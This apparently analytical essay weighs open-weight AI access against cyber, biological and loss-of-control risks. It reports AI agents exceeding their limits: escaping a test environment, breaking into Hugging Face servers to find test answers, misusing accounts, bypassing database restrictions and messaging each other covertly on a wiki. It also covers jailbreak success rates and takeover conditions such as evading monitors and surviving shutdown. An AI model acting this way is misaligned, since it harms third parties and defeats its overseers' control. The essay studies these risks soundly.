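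Even an attack on one organisation can do irreversible harm alongside a bounded financial loss. A criminal attack on Synnovis, a company that runs laboratory tests for London hospitals, cost £32.7 million and caused at least one patient's death, according to HSToday. The NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, according to *Cyber chief*. Such attacks could leave many hospitals without service at the same time.

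### What GLM-5.3 added

Part of the rise coincided with the spread of one open-weight model, GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in mid-August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, which was higher than the scores of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

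Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) examined GLM-5.3 in September. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, they found that it could build complete working attacks without human help, as Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview had done five months earlier. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, but never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that the weak safeguards significantly increased what malicious actors could do, and added that defenders could benefit from the same abilities.

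Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells the closed models that come out well in this comparison, so the finding needs support from elsewhere, and it has some. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. GLM-5.3 failed at the other ten, which is relevant when people describe it as a weapon. Epoch AI's researchers used the model to attack the Firefox browser and met no refusals from any provider, including Z.ai. They had described their work as a security exercise, and a criminal could give the same description.

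None of this proves that GLM-5.3 caused the autumn's attacks. The NCSC mentions open models in general, and other tools were improving at the same time.

More than a month after the weights came out, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that there was "little public evidence" of much change, and that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos itself had leaked in April. A flood of critical security flaws and an increase in reported hacks followed, in what people called "Black October". On 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), Lambert largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

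Lambert is right that a flaw is only one step towards a harm. An attacker still has to lure victims to a hostile website, for instance, and then profit from what they steal. But Lambert was wrong to rely on one quiet month. Attackers need time to learn a tool, and victims often take longer to notice a break-in, so the first month after a release would probably look calm whether or not the model was dangerous.

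### When equal access favours defenders

Whether attacks on shared software stay bounded depends largely on the offence–defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend. Even giving both sides the same model can change that balance.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and that attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with probability p, independently of each other. Defenders fix what they find. The attackers are left with the flaws that only they have found:

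usable flaws = 100 × p × (1 − p)

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, attackers and defenders search for them independently with equally good tools, and defenders fix every flaw they find. If the tools find a tenth of the flaws, attackers have 9 to use. That number rises to 25 when the tools find half, then falls to 9 when they find nine-tenths and to none when they find them all. Giving everyone better tools therefore increases the number of usable flaws at first and reduces it later. Garfinkel and Dafoe made a more general version of this argument in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), in which growing investment on both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later.

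A flaw remains on every machine that has not installed the update, but the formula assumes it disappears as soon as a defender finds it. Publishing the fix also shows attackers where to look. The time between publishing a fix and installing it is called the patch gap. For a set of Firefox fixes, Anthropic's study *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* found a median gap of 19 days before release. Firefox is fast by comparison with businesses, which often take many weeks or months to repair their systems.

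AI can now turn a public security fix into a working attack before users receive the fix. In Epoch AI experiments described in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), GLM-5.3 broke into all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attempt was limited to 48 hours, and the fastest took 12. Firefox and Chrome ship updates weekly, which was too slow to protect Firefox. Similar attacks on Chrome failed, although the researchers spent around $100,000 on computing for them. The researchers make no claim about the overall balance between attack and defence, but they advise developers to keep fixes private until they can ship them.

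Z.ai defends open release by arguing that small security teams and volunteer programmers should have the same tools as large companies, Baptista and Chen report. The argument has some merit. Hugging Face used the earlier GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web. A small team that cannot get into a restricted programme is better off with an open model than with none.

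But defenders can't use a model as freely as attackers can, even when both have the same one. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that AI will help attackers more in the short term because autonomous defensive systems are not yet reliable enough. An attacker loses very little if their agent crashes a stranger's server, but a hospital has a serious problem if its agent wrongly shuts down the hospital's own server, so it keeps a person in charge and moves more slowly.

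Equal access in cybersecurity favours defenders when they can find flaws first and deliver repairs before attackers can study them. At present, defenders need a period of unequal access to do this. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before comparable models became public. The four-to-seven-month lead that AISI measured helps only organisations that install the resulting fixes. In December, after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test AISI had built, the NCSC urged organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Few businesses can do both today. If they learn to, many attacks that now fail the test of independence could pass it.

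### Biological misuse

Protecting people against a new virus takes much longer than sending out a software update. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December, almost eleven months later. Nobody had developed a vaccine for a new disease so quickly before. The World Health Organization estimates that about 15 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have in normal years.

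The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to cut the time it takes to develop a vaccine to 100 days. In that time, an unchecked outbreak that doubles every five days would grow from one case to about a million. Even an approved vaccine must still be manufactured and given to billions of people. AI may speed up vaccine design, but it helps much less with the trials, manufacturing and delivery that take up most of the time. In Anthropic's reply to the July letter, Amodei also doubts openness in biology because defence takes years even in the best case.

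A contagious disease fails the test of independence by definition, because each infection can cause others. An outbreak has no obvious size limit short of the whole population, and its deaths are irreversible. We can only guess how often people would use AI to cause epidemics, because nobody has done it yet. The lack of cases so far is no more reassuring than the small country's ten quiet years. Natural epidemics have a longer record, but Cirillo and Taleb found a very heavy tail in it, which is a reason for more worry.

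Society can still make such misuse less likely. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel recommend stricter screening by companies that make DNA to order. This screening would work the same way whether a customer had used a hosted model, a downloaded one or no AI at all. It lowers the chance of an epidemic but does not limit how large one could become, so biological misuse still falls outside Premise 1.

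## What loss of control means and how access affects it

Loss of control can happen without anyone choosing to do harm, unlike an epidemic that a person deliberately starts using an AI that does what they want. Altman gives loss of control as his example of a risk to refuse, so the bounded-risk position depends on knowing what counts as loss of control and whether public access to AI makes it more likely.

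### Two definitions

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A developer loses control of a model on the day it is published, and an owner loses control of a stolen copy, but neither case meets the first condition, because whoever runs the copy still controls it. The second condition excludes ordinary malfunctions, such as an agent that deletes the wrong files before its user switches it off.

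The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which AI companies can sign to help show that they comply with EU law, defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This is the more practical definition, because a company can test for each of these abilities before anything goes wrong. It is also looser, because it would include a company being unable to stop its agents for one weekend. The stricter definition suits Premise 4 better, because a society could weigh a weekend without control against benefits, but may not be able to do the same with a permanent loss.

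### Incidents, takeovers and handovers

In a contained incident, AI systems act against their operators' wishes for hours or weeks, until people notice, stop them and repair the damage. OpenAI has written of "loss-of-control incidents", apparently in this looser sense. Contained incidents do not meet the stricter definition, because someone regains control and the losses are bearable.

In an active takeover, AI systems defeat people's attempts to stop them. Bengio and colleagues describe three conditions that would all have to be met. First, the systems would need to be able to hide their behaviour from monitors, carry out long plans and survive a shutdown, for example by copying themselves to other computers. Second, they would need a tendency to use these abilities against people's wishes. Third, people would have to run them somewhere with enough access and authority to do great damage,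 such as a power grid or a cloud computing platform. Experts disagree about whether this will ever happen. Some consider human extinction a plausible result, while others expect AI will never have these abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem in time.

The tendency could arise by accident. Training rewards a model for results, so the model may learn an unintended aim that earns the same rewards as the intended one. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. This kind of misalignment was harmless in the experiment, but it could do serious harm in a system that people could not correct.

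A gradual handover involves no resistance. People let AI systems make more and more decisions because the systems are faster or cheaper, until the people nominally in charge can neither do the work themselves nor judge whether it is right. Suppose a town council votes every year on a budget drafted by an AI system. The councillors can reject it, but once nobody at the town hall knows how to write another, they have little choice but to approve it. Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control and mostly leave it aside. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue for taking it seriously in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), on the grounds that governments and companies serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation, and may serve them less as AI takes over that work. Altman's worry that society could drift in a strange direction without any malice is also about passive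 loss of control.

Misuse differs from loss of control because a person is in control throughout and wants the result. Much of the case against open weights is about misuse. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, cites evidence from the Internet Watch Foundation that offenders prefer open models for making sexual images of children because the models run offline, where detection is unlikely. This is a serious harm, but it is not a loss of control in either sense. Misuse could also lead to an AI takeover. Bengio and colleagues point out that someone might direct an AI system to escape human control, out of malice or in the belief that AI should be free.

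### What OpenAI's agents did in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. The test environment was supposed to have no open connection to the internet, and the models ran without many of the safeguards OpenAI uses in its public products. The models got out and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, looking for the test answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the intrusion to a research model that the company never meant to release, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol.

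The agents ran their own programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's internal messaging system, and copied some private test material into a public dataset. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the only customer assets the agents reached were test solutions stored in five datasets. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in an update to its first statement, *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident*, that the agents also used four accounts on other online services without permission. They gained administrator access to a research cluster within OpenAI as well. OpenAI says its products and its customers' data were unaffected.

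Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company disclosed its role two days later. OpenAI could have acted much sooner, because one of its teams had seen an agent reach the internet without permission in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not understand what was happening. After the intrusion, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model. Altman said the attack had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026).

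More cases emerged in September, and OpenAI did not reveal all of them itself. Fortune (2026) reported that outside researchers had discovered its agents passing messages to each other on an almost dormant German programming wiki, which they used for about two months. Another Fortune (2026) article describes agents making close to 30 edits to a high-school teacher's chemistry wiki. The agents also got around restrictions on an FBI database, though the crime figures in it were meant for the public. On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with reports on six further cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour. It later disclosed that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways, according to Global News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026).

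By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of possible unauthorised activity by its agents. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) explains that a notice does not prove a break-in, because OpenAI also sends one when it cannot tell whether the information an agent reached was meant to be public. In one confirmed case, an agent bypassed access restrictions on Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June, and the Australian authorities learned of it in September. OpenAI had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face intrusion, but it was still searching about 50 petabytes of records, which cost more than $500,000 a day, and expected to send more notices.

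### Bounded harms and a warning

These harms were bounded, judging by the known damage. Hugging Face had to replace credentials and repair its systems, but it stayed in business, and OpenAI regained control of its agents. Reading old records at half a million dollars a day is expensive, but a company of OpenAI's size can afford it.

The incidents meet the other tests less well than fraud did. OpenAI had to search so many records because it did not know how often its agents had done such things. The cases were also not independent, because agents that were supposed to work separately shared stolen credentials and ways of breaking in. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded some of this behaviour, which gave many agents the same fault at once. Hugging Face can change its passwords, but nobody can be sure of recovering private data once an agent has put it on a public page. The harm was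 bounded, but neither OpenAI nor its victims understood it at the time.

OpenAI called the July incident a "warning shot". That description can be checked against the conditions Bengio and colleagues set out for a takeover. In February 2026 they reported that AI agents could not yet work alone for long enough, and that agents had persisted despite countermeasures only in certain laboratory settings. Five months later, OpenAI's agents kept up an attack for days. When the company rebuilt the internal service the agents had been using to communicate, the agents found a new way to communicate through it within days. The first condition, that agents can work alone for long enough, is therefore closer to being met than it was in February.

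The evidence on the second condition, the tendency to act against people's wishes, is mixed. The agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they sought power for its own sake. Some refused to take part when they saw what the others were doing. But even this trivial aim led to a serious intrusion. Most of the agents already had the answer the test required, and many kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they wrongly believed that the scoring required more. Axios also reports that AISI found every model it tested tried to cheat on its hacking evaluations at least some of the time, so the tendency is not confined to OpenAI's models.

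OpenAI's own tests support the view that this was an ordinary security failure with a known remedy. The model's tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI ran it with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. The company also says that the monitoring system it was using in late August would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, although by then it had improved the system using what it learned from its investigation. But OpenAI, one of the world's leading laboratories, already had the ChatGPT safeguards and an earlier form of the monitoring before the incident, and it applied neither to the tests in which the incident occurred. TechSpot reports that OpenAI later paused training of its most powerful models after another containment failure. The incidents caused bounded harm, and they differ from a takeover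 because people could still shut the agents down. A more capable model might not leave them that option, so the incidents are also a credible warning of unbounded harm.

### How wider access could raise the risk

Public access to AI raises the chance of losing control of it in some ways and lowers it in others. If access had no effect on that chance, society could keep access and refuse to accept loss of control without any trade-off.

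The clearest danger is that nobody can recall open weights. OpenAI ended the July incident by locking the model away. If the model had been available for download, OpenAI could have stopped only its own copy. The others would have kept running, with the same tendency to break into things when a task proved too hard. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, add that a safety test applies only to the version tested. Others can retrain a published model, merge it with another or build it into an agent, and nobody has to test the result. They cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a large Meta model for less than $200. Özcan and colleagues note that thousands of models with their safeguards removed are already available on Hugging Face.

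Laboratories use training to make a model honest and willing to accept correction. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an essay about open models, argues that guardrails of this kind, which Anthropic relies on partly to prevent loss of control, offer almost no protection once anyone can retrain the model. Most people who train away a model's refusals want it to answer forbidden questions, and explaining lock-picking does not bring a model closer to a takeover. But the same retraining may also make the model less honest or less willing to accept correction, perhaps without the user noticing.

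Wider access also means more operators, and some of them will be careless. Suppose each organisation that runs a capable agent has a probability p of letting it escape in a given year, independently of the others. With n such organisations,

chance of at least one escape = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each organisation has a 1% chance of an escape in a year, five laboratories have about a 5% chance of at least one, and 500 organisations have a 99% chance. OpenAI's agents escaped despite its large security team, so 1% may be too low for a small company running a downloaded model. However, this calculation doesn't account for severity. Hundreds of escapes by weak agents might do less damage than one by an agent that can copy itself and resist removal.

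A few operators will want the AI to escape. In April 2023 an anonymous user gave an agent called ChaosGPT the goal of destroying humanity. It searched the internet for powerful weapons and posted threats on Twitter, but caused no harm. ChaosGPT ran on a model hosted by OpenAI, so hosting a model does not prevent such attempts. But the provider can close the user's account before they try again with a stronger model.

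Access could also speed up the race between developers. A company that expects a free rival to match its product within months has less time to make money from each model, which gives it a reason to cut testing short. Bengio and colleagues observe that competitive pressure can lead companies to spend less on safeguards when these are costly or slow. This is the weakest of the arguments, because the leading closed laboratories would race one another even if nobody published weights. Hosted services probably speed up the race at least as much as published weights do, since their revenue pays for the next model. Companies also sometimes slow down despite competition, as OpenAI did when it paused training.

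### How wider access could lower the risk

Published weights let outsiders study a model's internals, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2025) lists more open research and testing among their advantages. Small chances add up across many researchers, as they do across many careless operators. If each of 500 outside teams has a 1% chance of finding a dangerous tendency in a model, at least one of them will almost certainly find it. The discovery is less useful when the weights are public, because the developer can correct its next model but not the copies already in use. But learning how such tendencies arise can help every developer, including those with closed models.

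Some of this research does not require public release. After the July incident, OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, to investigate the behaviour of its models, and they published their own report. A company can therefore let selected outsiders study its most dangerous models without giving the public a copy. The weakness of this arrangement is that the company chooses the partners and the terms.

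Wide use may also provide earlier warning. When many people use a model, they run into failures that its developer never thought to test for, ideally while the model is still too weak to do much harm. OpenAI releases successively stronger models for this reason. That practice did not help in July, because the public had never used the model mainly responsible. Open models are even less suited to giving the first warning, since they reach each level of ability some months after closed ones.

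The public did have information about the consequences. Hugging Face saw the intrusion on its own servers, and independent researchers found the messages on the German wiki because anyone could read it. After the intrusion, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and according to one of them the company refused to answer, Fortune reports. If OpenAI had been required to disclose incidents, they would have had their answer without anyone being given a new model. Most of the warning in 2026 came from openness about AI's failures, which is separate from wide access to AI.

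The last argument for wide access, also made in July's open letter, is that it avoids a single point of failure. If hospitals, banks and ministries all depended on one company's model, a hidden fault could affect all of them at once. Defenders would also have to rely on the supplier whose system had gone wrong. Hugging Face avoided this in July by using open models. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said the incident proved that safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". His company's business depends on open models, and Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complains that self-interest on all sides has distorted this debate, but the example is valid regardless of Delangue's interests.

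The case for equipping small teams of defenders also applies to loss of control. The programmer known as antirez points out that volunteers shut out of restricted programmes miss flaws they could have repaired, and those flaws would be as useful to an escaped AI agent looking for computers to run on as they are to criminals.

Publishing weights does not guarantee a variety of models. Toh and Jain note that a substantial share of the millions of models on public websites are altered versions of comparatively few originals. A fault in a popular original could survive in thousands of its descendants, and no single company could correct them all. Using models that different developers trained separately protects society from a single point of failure, and some of those models can be closed.

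### The models the public cannot use

Restricting public access may do nothing about the main danger. The most capable models exist inside a few laboratories before anyone else can use them. Laboratories also have reason to give these models unusual freedom, such as access to computing clusters, the company's code and the training of later models. Outsiders cannot see what happens there. If a takeover requires both great ability and this kind of access, a model inside a laboratory will probably be the first to have both, and banning its release would not make it any safer.

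The July incident is strong evidence for this argument. The research model responsible was for internal use only, and OpenAI was running it with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Developers have a reason to restrain a product, because it has to satisfy customers and be safe for strangers to use. When they test a model's hacking ability internally, they have a reason to loosen those restraints, because they want to see the most it can do. A rule that made release harder could even increase the danger if laboratories responded by keeping stronger models in internal use for longer.

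A gradual handover may also be under way inside the laboratories. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, reports that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, including in safety evaluations. Staff may then struggle to understand or verify the system of oversight. A manager who approves a new model based on tests that AI systems designed, ran and summarised is in much the same position as the councillors with their budget.

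The main reply is that open models soon reach the same level. OpenAI writes of its own incident that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon have comparable abilities. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI* criticises forecasts in which one or two closed laboratories produce nearly all of AI's important effects, arguing that they ignore powerful open models and the companies determined to keep publishing them.

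The reply is correct, but the argument still stands because the two concern different times. The first system capable of a takeover will probably be a closed one in a laboratory, so precautions that begin at release would come too late for it. If the laboratory gets through that period safely, open models of similar ability will follow, and the people who download them won't have to follow the laboratory's precautions. By then, defenders may have better models and, if the laboratory has shared what it learned, some experience of what goes wrong. An open model on rented computers would also start with much less access than one inside a major developer's network. The months in between are therefore useful only if people use them to prepare.

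### Which kinds of access matter

The table compares forms of access across the ways people could lose control of AI. Its entries are judgements based on the evidence above, which is strongest for contained incidents because nobody has yet seen an active takeover.

| Form of access | Contained incident | Active takeover | Gradual handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Has happened, with serious intrusions | Probably the first place it could occur | Possible as AI takes over research and oversight |
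| Public hosted service | Likely, but the provider can intervene | Lower risk while monitoring works | Probably the largest effect, because it reaches the most people |
| Open weights | Likely, and hard to count or stop | Rises as open models become more capable, with no recall | Adds to reliance on AI, but lets users avoid depending on one provider |

For an active takeover, the trade-off between access and safety is sharpest when a developer considers publishing the weights of a highly capable model, and much weaker for a hosted service. An office worker who uses ChatGPT to draft letters adds almost nothing to the chance that an AI system will escape, and cutting off that worker would not affect the models in OpenAI's research cluster. Refusing the risk of a takeover, as Premise 4 requires, therefore means controlling both what laboratories do with their strongest models before release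 and which weights they may publish.

Gradual handover is a problem for Premise 5, which relies on restricting only frontier models. The office worker may add to this risk after all, as one of hundreds of millions of people who let AI make a few more of their decisions each year. Older models are capable enough for this. A council that relies on a two-year-old model to write its budgets can forget how to write them itself. A rule that covers only frontier models could therefore prevent every takeover and still leave people with very little say over their own affairs.

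## Agency, liberty and the framing of liberty against safety

People hand more of their decisions to AI because they benefit from doing so. Premise 2 of the bounded-risk position is that the benefits of wide access, including the agency it gives people, outweigh the bounded harms. Premise 3 is that preventing nearly all those harms would leave too few people in control of AI, which would do more harm than it prevented. Economists have measured some of the benefits. Agency and concentrated power are harder to measure, and people who argue about them often mean different things by those terms.

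### What people gain from wide access

More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), an edited Chinese version of the October interview. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, several of whom worked for OpenAI, studied what a smaller population of users did with it in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). An automatic classifier sorted about 1.1 million conversations, so no researcher had to read them. Nearly 80% of use was for practical guidance, finding information or writing. By June 2025, 73% of messages were unrelated to paid work, up from 53% a year earlier. Use was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest.

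Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated what this is worth to Americans in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025). They asked people to choose between keeping generative AI (AI that produces text, images and the like) and giving it up for a month in return for money. By varying the sum, they found that users wanted $98 on average. About 82 million American adults used these tools regularly, so

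$98 × 12 months × 82 million users ≈ $96 billion a year

The published figure of $97 billion differs only because of rounding. Most of this value never appears in company accounts, because many people use the tools for free or would pay far more than the price.

The estimate is for 2024, when the FBI counted $16.6 billion in reported losses from all online crime, whether or not it involved AI. On these figures, American users gained almost six times as much from AI as Americans reported losing to online crime. This supports Premise 2 as far as fraud is concerned, but the comparison leaves out unreported crimes and rare disasters.

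The comparison is also between full access and none, although governments usually choose between a little more access and a little less. Suppose that identity checks for the most advanced hacking help would cost users 1% of AI's value, or about $1 billion a year, and prevent 10% of reported online crime, or about $1.7 billion. The checks would be worthwhile, even though AI as a whole is worth far more than the crime costs. Premise 2 can therefore be true even if many restrictions are worthwhile.

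Adding up what each user would demand can also mislead. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues found that students wanted about $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while others stayed on it. Many of the same students would have paid for everyone to leave, and the average was $28. They valued the app partly because they didn't want to be left out. Nobody has shown that AI works this way, but a student whose classmates all use AI, or a job applicant whose rivals do, might well demand $98 to give it up even if they wish nobody had it.

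Workplace experiments give more direct evidence of usefulness. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers as their company introduced an AI assistant in stages. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. The most experienced workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. Novices gained most, which is encouraging for wide access.

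Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) had less encouraging results when they gave some small business owners in Kenya an AI adviser through WhatsApp. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports no clear effect on average. Businesses that were already doing well improved by about 15%, but weaker ones did about 8% worse, apparently because their owners took on harder problems and followed advice that didn't suit them. The adviser ran on GPT-4, which today's models far surpass, so the size of these effects is out of date. Even with better advice, owners would still need to judge which parts of it to use. Sam Altman is more optimistic and predicts "the greatest boom in people starting smaller businesses", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026).

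Falling costs make wide access possible. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. An ability that only companies can afford this year may be within reach of students and scammers the year after next.

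Nearly all this evidence is about hosted services, so it does little to support publishing weights, whose separate benefits these studies did not measure.

### Choosing for oneself

Agency can mean a person's ability to choose and pursue their own goals, or a share in collective decisions, such as whether schools use AI or how quickly companies develop it. Altman's defence of "people having the agency" draws on both meanings. Business Today (2026) reported in February that Altman wanted AI to expand human agency, and that he thought broad access was the safest path because it would stop one company or nation from controlling the most advanced systems. But evidence that AI increases one kind of agency is weak evidence that it increases the other. A shopkeeper in a dictatorship, for example, could use an excellent chatbot to run the shop and still have no vote.

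AI clearly gives some people more choice. A tenant who cannot afford a lawyer can use it to find out whether an eviction notice is valid, and someone who writes poorly in the local language can use it to apply for a better job. People can rely on this help, as they rely on a map, without losing agency. Reliance becomes a problem when they lose an ability they would want to keep, or can no longer tell whether the help serves their own aims.

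Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested how using AI affects students' ability in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), a study of nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without it, but 17% worse on an exam taken without AI. Other students used a version that withheld the answers and gave hints prepared with teachers' help. They did even better in practice, and about as well in the exam as students who had practised without AI.

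Skilled adults may lose abilities too. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot bowel growths. In procedures without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The clinics did not assign patients at random, so something other than AI may explain part of the fall. If AI caused the fall, the doctors had become less able to work without it, and nobody had asked them whether they wanted that.

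AI can also change what a person wants or believes, which is harder to notice. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side. These people argued for that side more often, and in a later survey their own opinions had moved the same way. Most did not notice the assistant's slant. The researchers chose that slant, but a company could produce one by accident through ordinary training. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler, Altman was asked whether AI could change people's minds accidentally. Even a slight, unintended slant in an assistant with more than a billion users could move public opinion.

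Whether AI adds to individual agency therefore depends a good deal on its design. The Turkish students learned well with one version of a model and badly with another. On a hosted service, the provider chooses the version, and it may earn more from one that people enjoy than from one that teaches them.

### A share in the decision

AI could also help people make decisions together. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) trained a model to read the opinions of small groups of British participants and draft statements that each whole group might endorse. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided after the discussion. The experiment did not give participants any power to act on what they had agreed.

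Most accounts of democratised AI leave out that power. Altman has long acknowledged the problem. Louise Liebeskind's 2023 essay in The New Atlantis, *Sam Altman Doesn't Want To Be Your AI King*, recalls that in 2016 he wanted much of the world to elect representatives to a board that would govern AI. In 2023 he suggested that governments and international institutions write a document for AI developers to follow. Liebeskind doubted that either would work. She imagined Thomas Newcomen, who built an early steam engine in 1712, inviting monarchs and serfs to a summit on its future. None of them could have foreseen the Industrial Revolution. She argued that democratic deliberation is slow, and that people cannot deliberate well about a problem they haven't yet seen. She concluded that Altman's project had a democratic part and an autocratic part, and that he could not have both.

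Her point about foresight partly supports wide access. People who have used AI for three years can judge it better than people who have only read about it, just as a miner in 1750 knew more about steam engines than Queen Anne had. But their judgement affects decisions only if some institution acts on it. In August 2025 OpenAI removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT on the day it introduced GPT-5. Many users were upset, and within days the company restored the old model for paying customers. The users had influence as customers but no right to be consulted, and people who did not use ChatGPT had no influence.

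### From fear to domination

Altman has warned that the fear of losing control of AI could itself concentrate power. In August 2026 he told the podcaster David Senra that some people are so nervous about the risks, and feel such a strong need to protect the world, that they conclude "we should trade off a lot of liberty for safety". SiliconANGLE took this as a reference to Amodei. Altman's alternative was "for people to deeply control the future".

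Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI and teaches computer science at Harvard, raises the same worry in *All Watched Over* (2026), on the blog Windows on Theory. He wrote it after a discussion with Altman but speaks only for himself. The title comes from a 1967 poem by Richard Brautigan that inspired Californian hobbyists of the 1970s, who wanted to replace the huge computers of companies like IBM with small, cheap ones that anybody could own. Barak fears that AI is moving in the opposite direction. He cites a passage in which Amodei, while stressing his uncertainty, imagines AI systems distributing resources to people based on what the systems judge worth rewarding. To Barak, this looks much like a benevolent dictatorship.

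Put in order, the argument runs as follows:

1. Fear of catastrophe leads governments or companies to restrict AI.
2. Restriction leaves advanced AI in the hands of a few controllers.
3. The few controllers come to dominate everyone else.

Domination here has the meaning the philosopher Philip Pettit gave it in *Republicanism* (1997). One person dominates another if they can interfere in the other's choices as they please, even if they never do. For example, a slave whose master is kind and never interferes is still dominated. This definition explains why Barak objects to a benevolent AI dictator as well as a cruel one.

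Barak points to the anti-communist campaigns of the McCarthy period and to surveillance by the US National Security Agency. He writes that Soviet spies and terrorists were real threats, but that people later judged that the loss of freedom had not been worth it. Altman goes further, claiming that humanity has suffered long-term harm every time it gave up freedom for security, according to Politis' *Sam Altman Reveals His Biggest Fear About Artificial Intelligence*. This is false as a general rule. Laws against drunk driving restrict freedom for safety, and few people think they have harmed society.

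Restrictions can also be temporary. For decades the US government treated strong encryption as a kind of weapon and limited its export, partly for fear of how enemies and criminals would use it, but it lifted most of the limits by 2000. And fear doesn't always lead to restrictions. In 2026, Washington decided not to ban Chinese open-weight models. Barak's examples are good evidence that governments sometimes overreact, but they don't show that any particular safety rule is an overreaction. Barak himself asks for safeguards, and for evidence about the risks and how well the safeguards work.

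Whether restricting AI leaves it under the control of a few depends on the kind of restriction. A rule that only one laboratory may build advanced AI would concentrate control by definition, but a rule that every advanced model must pass the same safety test would not, though small companies would find the test harder to pay for. Governments test new medicines strictly, and many companies still make medicines.

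Control may also become concentrated without any safety rules. Barak notes that greater intelligence has so far required ever more computing power, data and electricity, and that the few parties able to afford these might capture all the value. He thinks concentration could be the "default path". If he is right, much of the danger would exist even under minimal regulation, and Premise 3 counts against restriction only to the extent that restriction adds to that danger.

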